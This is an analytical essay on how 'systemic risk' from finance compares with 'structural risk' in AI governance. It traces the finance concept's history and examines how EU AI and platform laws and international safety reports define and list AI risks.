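# Structural risk and systemic risk in AI governance: what the concept from finance offers

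## What systemic risk and structural risk mean, and where each idea began

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a whole system breaks down because failures spread through it or strike many of its parts at once. It has been a central concern of bank regulators since the financial crisis of 2008. Structural risk is a newer term from AI governance, the field that studies how rules and institutions can steer the development and use of AI. The term refers to risk that arises from the incentives and environment that shape the decisions of people, companies and states, and that would remain largely unchanged if any one of them behaved differently.

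Systemic risk concerns how far harm reaches across a system, while structural risk concerns where harm comes from. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, to mean large-scale harm specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products.

### Three definitions of systemic risk

The most general definition of systemic risk comes from *What Is Systemic Risk*, in which Kaufman and Scott (2003), an economist and a law professor, define it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". They say the evidence for it is that most or all of the parts move together. In banking, failures cluster in one country or in several. In securities markets, many prices fall at the same time.

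Kaufman and Scott found three explanations in the literature for why the parts move together. The first is one big shock that hits the whole economy. The second is a chain reaction in which Bank A defaults on a loan from Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), B defaults on Bank C, and so on. Only Bank A needs to be directly affected by the original shock. A governor of the Bank of England compared such firms to mountaineers roped together. The third explanation does not depend on direct links between firms. One firm fails, investors do not yet know which other firms hold similar assets, and they pull their money out of everything that looks similar while they find out. Kaufman and Scott call this a common shock, or "reassessment shock".

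The evidence they reviewed points more to common shocks than to chain reactions. Trouble at one American bank had spread almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar exposures, and they found little evidence that one bank's insolvency had caused solvent banks to fail. Claudio Borio, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution through which central banks cooperate, reached a similar view from a wider set of countries. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation*, accepted that the failure of a single mismanaged bank can spread, but judged such cases minor compared with the crises in Latin America, the Nordic countries, Japan and East Asia, where many institutions had exposed themselves to the same economic risks. Both works predate the 2008 crisis, so they cannot show how contagion worked in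 it. They do show that a definition limited to chain reactions would miss much of what regulators fear.

In *Systemic Risk*, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz (2008) nevertheless made the chain central to the definition. Schwarcz complained that existing definitions did not agree. One started with any "event", another with a modest economic shock, and another with a default by one market participant, and the consequences varied just as much. They shared only a trigger followed by a chain of bad economic consequences. Schwarcz built on this to define systemic risk as the risk that a shock sets off either a chain of failures among markets or institutions or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, so that capital (here, the money that businesses raise to operate and invest) costs more or becomes harder to get.

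This version includes markets, as well as banks, as possible links in the chain. Schwarcz's example is Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, which is a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy investors. The fund had diversified its investments, but it lost hundreds of millions of dollars when Russia's default on its bonds in August 1998 disrupted bond prices. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, feared that if the fund defaulted, the firms on the other side of its contracts would all rush to close their positions at once, prices would move sharply, and some credit markets might stop working for days. It brokered a settlement of the fund's debts. In Schwarcz's reading, the danger came from the size of the fund's exposure to other firms, not from its legal form as a hedge fund.

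European Union legislators defined systemic risk more broadly, without requiring a chain or co-movement. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which created a European Systemic Risk Board to watch over the whole financial system, defines it in Article 2(c) as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy (the economy outside finance). The article adds that every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree. A 2019 amendment, still in force, makes clear that the real economy at risk may be that of a single member state.

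| Definition | What goes wrong | How it happens | Harm beyond finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Scott | A whole system breaks down | Most or all parts move together, for whatever reason | Not required |
| Schwarcz | Markets or institutions fail, or financial institutions lose heavily | In a chain that a shock sets off | Capital costs more or becomes scarcer |
| European Union | The financial system suffers a disruption | In any way | Potentially serious, for the real economy and the internal market |

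Suppose that every large bank in a country holds the same kind of property loan and property prices collapse. Kaufman and Scott's definition fits if the banking system breaks down, and the EU's fits if the wider economy could suffer badly. Schwarcz's fits less easily because the banks fail together rather than in a chain, although panic selling would probably soon start one. The EU wording is the most convenient for an authority that wants to act early, since nobody has to prove how the damage would spread. It is also the poorest guide to a remedy, because the right remedy depends on how the damage spreads. Limits on what banks may lend each other can stop a chain of failures, but they do nothing about loans that all the banks have made to the same property developers.

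None of the three definitions is precise. Gerald Dwyer, in the Atlanta Fed's *What Is Systemic Risk Anyway* (2009), preferred Kaufman and Scott's wording to one that the Group of Ten, a forum of rich countries, had proposed in 2001. The Group of Ten's definition of the event included a cause, loss of value or confidence, and was broad enough to cover an earthquake, a jump in the oil price or a coup. Yet Dwyer conceded that "breakdown" may also be hard to define exactly. Another Atlanta Fed commentary described Kaufman and Scott's definition as probably the best in print, but raised the question of whether anyone could tell precisely if the run on Northern Rock, a British bank, had put the system at risk of breakdown. The EU's word, "disruption", is even vaguer than "breakdown".

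### How the term reached the 2008 crisis

The vagueness goes back to the term's origin. "Systemic risk" came out of policy debates, as the Atlanta Fed essay notes, and policymakers used it before there was a theory of it. Dwyer searched EconLit, a database of economic research, and found that the first paper with the term in its title was a 1994 book review.

Ozgöde, in *The Emergence of Systemic Financial Risk*, credits William Cline, an economist at a Washington research institute, with coining the term "systemic risk" during the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s. In 1981 the nine largest American banks had lent developing countries more than twice the banks' own capital, with Brazil and Mexico the largest borrowers. Cline had earlier tried to predict which countries would have trouble repaying. Now he asked whether the banking system could survive if a big borrower stopped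 paying, whatever the reason. His 1984 book included "systemic risk" in its subtitle. The concept in finance still reflects this shift from forecasting a shock to examining the system it would hit.

Central banks took up the term when considering a more technical matter, the netting of payments. If Bank A owes Bank B 100 and B owes A 90, the two can settle with a single payment of 10. By the late 1980s banks wanted to do this across borders, in several currencies and among many banks at once. A working party of central bankers examined the plans in a BIS report of February 1989, in which systemic risks were already "of particular concern". A second committee, chaired by Alexandre Lamfalussy, produced the BIS's *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), better known as the Lamfalussy report.

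The committee defines systemic risk purely as a chain reaction, in which one institution fails or runs short of cash, cannot pay what it owes on time, and so causes others to fail or run short. The committee had in mind the 1974 failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a German bank, which exposed a danger in foreign exchange trading. A bank may pay out one currency before it receives the other, and lose the full amount if its partner fails in between. Netting can shrink such exposures, and the BIS report said it could cut the value of settlement payments by 80 percent or more in some cases. But the report warned that netting can also raise systemic risk. If a court refuses to recognise the net sum, banks could lose many times what they had planned for. And when one central body stands between all the participants, much of the risk is concentrated in that body.

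The committee also worried about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the loss. Banks that counted on a central bank rescue might design netting schemes with too few safeguards. Concern about rescues therefore predates the bailouts of 2008 and has accompanied the concept of systemic risk from the start.

After 1990 the meaning of systemic risk widened from payments between banks to markets (the hedge fund rescue of 1998) and to confidence and the wider economy (the Group of Ten's definition of 2001). According to *Alexandre Lamfalussy and the origins of the BIS macro-prudential approach*, Lamfalussy was still issuing warnings in 2006, when he pointed to a worldwide excess of cheap money that was feeding asset bubbles and pushing down the price of risk. In October 2007, when the American market in subprime mortgages (home loans to less creditworthy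 borrowers) was in trouble, Schwarcz testified at a congressional hearing on systemic risk. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed the following March. By November 2010 the phrase was in the name of a European Union body, the European Systemic Risk Board. The EU said the body was needed because supervisors had failed to foresee the build-up of excessive risk across the system.

### Systematic risk, and two kinds of regulation

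"Systematic" risk, an older and better-defined idea, is the part of an investor's risk that diversification cannot remove. Someone who owns shares in 500 companies loses little if one goes bankrupt, but a recession will lower the value of nearly all of them. In standard asset-pricing theory, systematic risk is the risk that comes with movements of the whole stock market. Schwarcz wanted regulators to save intervention for systemic breakdowns and leave ordinary downturns largely alone, because those downturns help markets correct themselves.

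The boundary between systematic and systemic risk is less clear than the definitions suggest. If the worst banking crises come from exposures that many banks share, as Borio argued, then systemic crises often arise from systematic risk. A recession is a systematic risk even if every bank survives it, and it can become systemic when banks have borrowed so heavily that they fail together.

Preventing that takes a different kind of supervision from the traditional one. Traditional, or microprudential, regulation aims to keep each individual firm safe, chiefly to protect its depositors and investors. Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole system stable, including against risks that no single firm sees, and so to spare the economy the cost of a crisis. Borio notes that this cost can easily exceed a tenth of a country's annual output.

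He compares a country's banks to the securities in an investor's portfolio. A microprudential supervisor limits the worst losses each bank might suffer and accepts whatever total results. A macroprudential supervisor starts from the worst loss that the whole portfolio can be allowed to make and sets each bank's requirements by how much that bank adds to it. Two banks that look equally safe in isolation could therefore face different rules if one of them tends to lose money when all the others do.

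The approaches also differ over where risk comes from. Microprudential rules treat it as something that happens to a bank, while the macroprudential view is that banks partly create it. When markets fall, it is prudent for one bank to sell assets and lend less. If all of them do it, prices fall further, borrowers fail, and every bank is worse off than before. Borio sees a similar problem in booms, and asks whether a bank manager can reasonably be expected to accept a sure loss of market share for a distant hope of winning it back in a slump. Schwarcz compares the problem to a common pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze. No firm gains enough from its own restraint to hold back for the system's sake. This argument about incentives closely resembles what AI writers would later call structural risk.

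Supervisors were slow to act on the macroprudential idea. *The term “macroprudential”* (Clement, 2010) traces the word to a meeting of bank supervisors in 1979, when loans to developing countries were growing fast. A Bank of England paper from that year explained that supervising each bank separately was not enough, because each bank's lending may grow at a rate that looks sustainable even when the growth in total lending does not. The supervisors' committee was reluctant to use its rules to address this problem, and the word was dropped from the public statement that followed. The term remained obscure for decades. Clement's internet search found about 5,000 references to it from 2000 to the end of 2007, and 123,000 from January 2008 to early 2010.

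### Systemic risk outside finance

Meanwhile, the term had also come into use outside banking. *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, applied it to "the systems on which society depends", such as health services, transport, energy, food and water supply, and telecommunications. The report covered natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, and expressly excluded financial markets. Like the financial literature, it deals with the effects of connections. Networks of transport, trade and information help people share warnings and organise relief, but they also create more routes along which damage can spread.

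Scientists who study complex systems use the term more abstractly. In 2009, Darryll Hendricks, a finance practitioner quoted in the Atlanta Fed essay, borrowed from them to define systemic risk as the risk that a system moves from one stable state to a much worse one, where feedback makes the change hard to reverse. Dwyer thought this definition was a promising start for analysis but said its economic content was "zero". In a 2013 *Nature* article on globally networked risks, the physicist Dirk Helbing argued that strongly connected systems can become unstable without any outside shock, even when skilled, well-informed people run them.

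The wider sense can apply to a power grid or a network of AI systems, but it gives less guidance on how to respond to a risk. In the financial sense, a bank supervisor can list who owes what to whom and work out which firms a default would ruin. A flood, an epidemic and a computer virus may all be systemic in the OECD's sense, but they spread by different routes and at different speeds, so the shared label is little help in deciding what to do about any of them.

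### Structural risk in AI governance

The idea of structural risk from AI has a clearer starting point. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published in February 2019, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to sorting the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when someone uses the technology to do wrong, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies aimed at that step, such as punishing the culprit or improving the software. The causes often lie much further back, in the situation that made a risky choice attractive or hard to avoid.

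Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example of structural risk is the European railways of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis full of fear and uncertainty into a general war. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. As they acknowledge, historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of structural risk than as proof that it caused the war.

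When a harm is viewed as misuse or an accident, one person acting differently, such as a less malicious user or a more careful engineer, could have made it much less likely. On a structural view, changing one person's behavior would often make almost no difference to the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

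AI and the structure in which people make decisions can each change the other. Their main example of AI changing that structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons at all. They thought it remained to be seen how plausible this was. They also count several less dramatic harms as structural risks, such as monopoly, if AI gives large companies a growing advantage, and the loss of privacy, if AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and more profitable to sell.

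Existing structures also shape how people build and use AI. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that better engineering might have helped, but so would changing the pressures on the engineers.

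Whether a risk counts as structural can depend on whether one applies the counterfactual to a single event or to a whole industry. If Uber's engineers had left the brake on, that crash would probably not have happened, which makes it look like an ordinary accident with someone to blame. The structural claim is about how often companies under such pressure take such shortcuts, and one cautious team would not lower that rate much. In their short essay, Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell analysts where to look, but they offer no way to measure how much of a risk is structural. They also lack the decades of data on failures and losses that support the financial concept.

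Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change the incentives of all competitors at once, but no authority can do this between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of those weapons put American forces at a disadvantage. A government in that position may adopt the weapons even if it fully understands the danger.

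### "Structural" in the language of bank supervisors

European bank supervisors use the word "structural" differently. They divide systemic risk into a cyclical part, which grows during credit booms and shrinks afterwards, and a structural part, which persists whatever the state of the economy. A banking sector carries structural systemic risk if it is very large for its country or consists of a few closely connected banks.

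A central bank might write of "structural risk" because most banks rent their AI models from the same two suppliers. It would probably mean that this dependence will persist through the business cycle. To describe a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, the central bank would also need to explain why each bank would be worse off choosing a different supplier while its competitors kept theirs.

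## Finding out which meaning a law or report uses

Several influential documents on AI risk use "systemic" for roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called "structural". Others use it for something that neither they nor bank supervisors had in mind. The label alone is a poor guide, but four questions usually bring out what the writers mean:

1. Which system do they have in mind?
2. Does the risk come from that system, or does it threaten it?
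3. Does the harm have to spread in order to count?
4. Are incentives the cause?

For a bank supervisor, the system consists of banks, markets and payment networks. In writing about AI, it may be a piece of software, an online platform, an industry or a whole society, and a writer can switch between these meanings within a page. In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) distinguishes risks that come from systems from risks that threaten them. A chatbot that tells one patient to take a dangerous dose is an example of the first kind, and a panic that closes a country's banks is an example of the second.

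Writers also use "spread" loosely, to mean any of three things. One failure may cause the next, as when a bank defaults and ruins its lenders. One fault may affect all the users of a product at once. Or many people may be harmed separately, without a common fault and without one harm causing another. Financial regulators worry about contagion and shared faults, but they don't call a risk systemic just because it causes many separate losses.

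The question about incentives comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who ask whether the danger would remain much the same if one company or government behaved differently. A document that traces a danger to competition is about structural risk, even if it never uses the word "structural".

### How "systemic" became the third category

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a December 2022 paper on the bill that became the EU's AI law, still used the older label. It divided the dangers of AI into "accident, misuse, and structural risks" and cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last of these. Seven months later, *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), a policy brief for a German think tank, also used three categories, but named them unreliability, misuse and systemic risks.

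Maham and Küspert argue that systemic risks arise because a handful of companies build nearly all the leading models and society is adopting those models very quickly. They see three dangers. Economic power may become concentrated in the companies that control access to the models. The values that developers train into a few models may reach so many people that opinion becomes more uniform. And change may come too fast for schools, labour markets and public debate to adapt. As evidence that models carry values, they cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to a German voting-advice questionnaire repeatedly came closest to the Green party's positions. The study shows a political leaning in one product in 2023, but not that users' opinions moved towards it.

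Maham and Küspert write that systemic risks would remain even if a model were entirely reliable and nobody misused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had identified the same gap, so "systemic risk" here covers much of what they called "structural risk". However, Maham and Küspert discuss competitive pressure under accidents, in their chapter on unreliability, as a reason why companies or nations might use unreliable models with too little human oversight. That chapter also covers the danger most like a financial crisis, in which a flaw in one model passes to the many applications built on it. The main passages on competition and contagion are therefore outside the chapter on systemic risks.

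Later writers on the AI Act adopted this usage. For example, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* cites Maham and Küspert and describes systemic risks as centralised power, disruption of society and ideological uniformity.

A similar scheme reached a much larger audience through the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The review sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the review, quotes its description of systemic risks as those that come with "widespread deployment" of general-purpose AI. The review lists six: disruption of the labour market, a gap between countries in AI research, market concentration with single points of failure, environmental damage, loss of privacy, and copyright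 infringement. Only the single points of failure would count as systemic risk to a bank supervisor. Copyright infringement, for example, may happen millions of times without one case causing another.

The next edition listed fewer systemic risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, which they said left out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. The section on systemic risks has two headings, labour market effects and risks to human autonomy, and single points of failure no longer have their own. These omissions reflect a decision about what to cover and are not evidence that any of the missing risks had become smaller.

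Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, merged the vocabularies on purpose. To find out how academics describe systemic risks from AI, they searched three databases for papers that combined AI with any of a long list of phrases. The list included "systemic risk" and "structural risk", but also "existential risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact". The search produced 1,781 documents. Reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, settled their disagreements by discussion and kept 86 documents. From those the team drew 50 sources of risk and 13 categories:

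- loss of control over AI
- damage to democracy
- discrimination
- economic disruption
- environmental harm
- violations of fundamental rights
- failures of governance
- harm to animals, or to AI capable of suffering
- corrupted information
- irreversible social change
- concentrated power
- threats to security
- warfare

Uuk and colleagues list instability in the financial system, the original meaning of systemic risk, as one example under economic disruption. They acknowledge that their definition departs from the one used in finance. They took it from the AI Act because they expected the Act, as the first comprehensive AI law, to set a precedent for others.

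A paper that mentioned structural or existential risk but never used the word "systemic" could enter Uuk and colleagues' pool and help to fill a category of systemic risk. They also did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. The taxonomy is therefore a useful checklist of the large harms that worry researchers, but it cannot show that those harms have a common mechanism. Uuk and colleagues did observe that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate rather than strike suddenly. That sounds more like structural risk than like a bank run, although the debts behind a banking crisis also accumulate for years before the panic starts.

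### The Digital Services Act

European Union law uses "systemic risk" in two senses besides the financial one. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year and to take measures against them. A legal threshold for the number of users determines which services have these duties, but the Act does not define systemic risk.

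Article 34 instead lists the risks: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyses this list in detail. Palumbo reads the list as open-ended, so that a platform may have to consider further risks case by case.

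The law doesn't make clear which system the word "systemic" refers to. Sometimes it seems to be the platform, since the risks must stem from how the service is designed, how it works or how people use it. But elections and public debate are also systems, and they are what the law is meant to protect. Palumbo argues that both readings apply. If coming from a system were enough to make a risk systemic, legislators would have had no reason to create a new category, because an ordinary risk assessment already covers where a risk comes from.

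The law addresses spread more clearly. Its preamble directs platforms to consider how quickly and widely content may travel, and Article 34 specifically lists recommender systems, the software that decides which posts people see, among the factors a platform must examine. The law hardly covers incentives, because the list leaves out the competition for attention that may push every platform towards the same kind of design. If one company made its feed less addictive and lost its users to a rival, it would have reduced the systemic risk from its own service without changing the structural problem.

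Platforms and auditors have little guidance on how to assess systemic risk under the law. In September 2026, *Click, Branch, Audit*, a toolkit for judging the effects of large platforms on fundamental rights, still described methods for doing so as missing.

### The AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act of 2024 defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may be due to the models' reach or to actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", that is, through the businesses that build products on the models and the people who use them. Uuk and colleagues adopted this definition.

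Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

The EU AI Act's examples are in Recital 110 of its preamble. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and illegal, false or discriminatory content. They also include weapons development, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves. Only the last example is close to the financial idea. It is the risk that one event sets off a "chain reaction" affecting as much as a whole city or field of activity.

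The system under threat is therefore society, the EU market, or both, and the risk comes from a class of models. The harm must also be able to spread. Hacker and colleagues describe spread under the AI Act as vertical, from a model into the services built on it, whereas the Digital Services Act is about horizontal spread among a platform's users. In financial terms, vertical spread resembles correlated exposure more than contagion, because a thousand products can inherit the same fault from a model without passing it to each other. Neither the definition nor the recital mentions competition between developers.

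The hardest word in the definition is "specific". Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read it:

- The kind of risk must be found only in the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models. Help with building a biological weapon would qualify if the newest models gave an attacker much more of it than older ones did.
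- The risk must come from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if others have it too, such as writing text. Large-scale discrimination and false statements would then qualify easily.

They preferred the widest reading but concluded that the law supports the one in which "systemic" means greater risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which makes it a matter of degree, and the recital describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities. Official guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

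Oddly, this reading means that a harm equally bad in old and new models is not systemic in the AI Act's sense, however bad it is. Hacker and colleagues illustrate this with hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact in a language model's output. One study they cite found a rate of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for its successor, GPT-4. Both models are now old, but if newer models produce fewer false statements, the problem is hardly specific to them and may fall outside the definition, even while hundreds of millions of people rely on the answers. Hacker and colleagues see one narrow way that hallucinations could still qualify. A more advanced model's false statements may be so convincing that the total harm rises as the error rate falls.

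The comparison with the most advanced models also makes the category unstable. When better models appear, an older one can lose its classification even if it is as risky and as widely used as before. A platform's duties under the Digital Services Act do not depend on how it compares with the newest platform.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the AI Act's reference to the EU market limits which risks count. The Act requires a significant impact on the "Union market", while the Digital Services Act refers only to risks "in the Union". Palumbo thinks this may make no practical difference. EU legislators based both laws on their power to regulate the internal market, so under either law a risk to society may count because it indirectly affects that market. Hacker and colleagues argue that, because the laws share this legal basis, the AI Act's drafters could have left out the market condition,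 as the Digital Services Act's drafters did. They think the condition makes it harder to include harms to dignity or democracy. They recommend reading "market" broadly for now, to include the fundamental rights on which the EU market rests, and deleting the condition when legislators next revise the Act.

The two laws can apply to the same product. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a very large platform that builds a general-purpose model into its service and manages its risks under the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met the matching duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Palumbo takes this to suggest that the two concepts are close. Hacker and colleagues fear that the presumption will let combined effects go unnoticed. Their example is the social network X, whose built-in AI model, Grok, produced sexualised images of people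 without their consent. Assessing the model alone would underestimate how widely a social network could spread the images, while a traditional platform assessment would underestimate how many a model could produce.

### The Code of Practice and its short list

The AI Act's definition still leaves a developer to work out which risks to examine. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up and the EU published in July 2025, narrows the choice. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the code covers.

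According to Hacker and colleagues, the drafters argued over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or to give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, which are already happening but whose cost to companies is harder to predict. The code is a compromise. Its first appendix names five broad types of risk, one for each kind of harm in Article 3(65), including harm to fundamental rights. It repeats the article's other conditions and adds features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as high speed, effects that compound, and damage that is hard to reverse. Then it specifies four risks:

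- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- offensive use of AI in cyberspace
- harmful manipulation of people

Companies must consider the five broad types when they look for further systemic risks, so discrimination can still enter the assessment. Hacker and colleagues doubt that it often will, because the code gives much more prominence to the four risks it specifies.

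The Safety Report also covers all four subjects, but it puts manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Its two systemic headings, the labour market and human autonomy, are both missing from the code's four, although autonomy overlaps somewhat with manipulation. A company that told a regulator it had dealt with "systemic risks" could therefore mean either list.

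The groups that wrote these incompatible lists overlap. Carina Prunkl was a lead writer of the 2026 Safety Report and co-wrote the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, which counts loss of control, security threats and warfare as systemic risks.

### Texts that kept "structural"

Some writers on AI still use "structural", and they too now use it more broadly. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, "including reciprocal chains of events, incentive structures, and power asymmetries". Incentives are one item in the list, so a risk can be structural without involving them. The definition also omits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about what would happen if one actor behaved differently.

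Kilian builds on complex-systems research, in which the parts of a system react to one another and a small disturbance can grow until it changes the whole. The approach leads to three categories:

- In the first, something in society precedes the AI hazard. A developer releases an untested model because a rival is close behind.
- In the second, an AI system comes first and changes society. Recommendation algorithms may have made people's preferences more extreme, and so more predictable. Kilian presents this as a widely held belief, not as an established result.
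- In the third, cause and effect feed each other. States distrust one another's autonomous weapons, so each automates further, and tension rises on all sides.

Kilian concedes that sorting risks this way is a chicken-and-egg problem, because each kind of cause sets off the others. Many scientists also use "systemic" to mean feedback and cascades, so the answer to the question about spread is often yes. A text that uses only "structural" can therefore describe much of what complexity researchers call systemic risk.

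One of Kilian's examples of a structural cause of risk is software developers' strong custom of publishing their code, which can put powerful models in the hands of hostile states or criminals. Under this same custom, whether the risk is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense depends on how much one company's restraint would change. If ten companies can produce an equally powerful model and nine are willing to publish theirs, one company's restraint changes little, and the risk is structural in that sense. If only one company can produce such a model, its decision determines whether one is published, at least for a time.

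It can also be unclear what a wide definition leaves out. In Kilian's account, most AI risks have structural underpinnings. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post, goes further and calls the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, "like climate change", because competition leads even careful teams to cut corners on safety. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, another forum post, points out that malice and structural causes can contribute to the same harm. It adds that one could reserve the term for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that this category would have vague boundaries.

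If nearly every risk is structural, calling a risk structural does not distinguish it from others. The term can still direct attention to neglected causes, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed it as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accidents. When a report instead makes "structural" a separate category, a reader may want to check whether this has left incentives out of its chapters on misuse and accidents.

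### What the critics object to

Critics of the EU laws mostly accept that large digital systems need regulation, but they object that "systemic risk" does not tell companies or officials what to prevent. Palumbo illustrates the difficulty with fundamental rights, which belong to individuals. If a platform wrongly removes one person's post, it harms that person's freedom of expression, but it is hard to say which system has been damaged, or how many such removals would damage one. A regulator could count violations, or could ask whether public debate still works well enough for people to use their rights. These approaches may call for different remedies, and the laws do not choose between them.

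In a 2025 article on the Digital Services Act, Michele Loi, Matteo Fabbri and Andrea Ferrario make a related argument about what they call the convergence problem. As Hacker and colleagues summarise it, a computer scientist, a sociologist, a risk engineer and a lawyer can each identify and model systemic risks using their field's accepted methods and reach incompatible results. Neither platforms nor regulators have a principled way to reconcile these results. Bank supervisors also dispute their models, but they can check them against records of debts and past failures. There are no comparable records for society and, as Palumbo reports from the same article, no unified theory of how it might break down as a connected whole.

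Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues instead that legislators added the term "systemic risk" to the AI Act late in the negotiations because they did not know what general-purpose models would do, and that the term stands in for that ignorance. Carey describes three consequences.

The uncertainty becomes a permanent part of the law. A capability counts as high-impact if it matches those of the most advanced models, so the definition depends on whatever exists at the time. The computing threshold is also based on models that companies have already built. Carey uses EU fisheries policy, where the science is older than that of AI's effects on society, to show what can happen when lawmakers write an unsettled scientific view into law. Rules on the mesh of fishing nets let small fish escape, on the theory that this would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned the theory, because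 catching the largest fish removed the genes that would have produced large fish in future.

Companies also gain influence over what the term means. Developers know their models best, and Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure technically. Drafts of the Code of Practice had already moved fundamental rights to a list of other risks for possible consideration, and the final version left them out of its four risks. This fits Carey's prediction, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that some drafters thought weapons and loss of control were more dangerous.

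The Act's duties apply to models, but most harm occurs in the products people build from them. A general-purpose product based on a powerful model has few obligations beyond transparency unless someone uses it for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk. Carey notes that a model below the computing threshold could endanger many people if it became part of critical infrastructure, while one above it might pose no systemic risk.

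Carey's contrast with finance is less convincing. Carey describes financial systemic risk as failures inside the financial system, whereas the risks of AI arise both inside the technology and from its contact with society. But outside events, such as a collapse in property prices or a foreign government's default, can also trigger a financial crisis. The real difference is where the harm falls. Article 3(65) of the AI Act starts with harm to society at large, while a financial definition starts with damage to banks and markets and adds the wider economy only if the damage reaches it.

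Palumbo's most serious charge is that the two laws leave private companies to decide how to protect "civic discourse" and "public security", which are politically contested ideas. A platform that hides false but legal posts before an election, for example, has weighed free expression against the integrity of the vote, which would normally be a task for legislators or public authorities. Palumbo points out that large platforms already report restrictions on legal content as measures against systemic risk, although no European court has ruled that the law requires such restrictions. The European Commission supervises these decisions, but its influence may not always be visible, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether the company or the Commission made them.

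### A proposed replacement, and the case for a broad term

Hacker and colleagues go beyond criticism and propose their own test, drawn from definitions in finance, complexity science and other fields. It has four criteria:

- The harm is large in scale and scope.
- It is collective, so that the damage exceeds the sum of what individuals suffer.
- It may be irreversible.
- It arises in a complex, interconnected system, where effects can cascade and are hard to predict.

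They also describe four levels at which such a risk can appear. A single model may fail after many organisations have come to depend on it. Several models may fail together because they learned from similar data. A model may combine with a platform, as Grok did with X. Or an institution may build a model into its decisions, as when police forces use predictions based on biased records to decide where to send patrols. The levels are more practical than the criteria because each gives a regulator something to look for, such as a shared supplier or similar training data.

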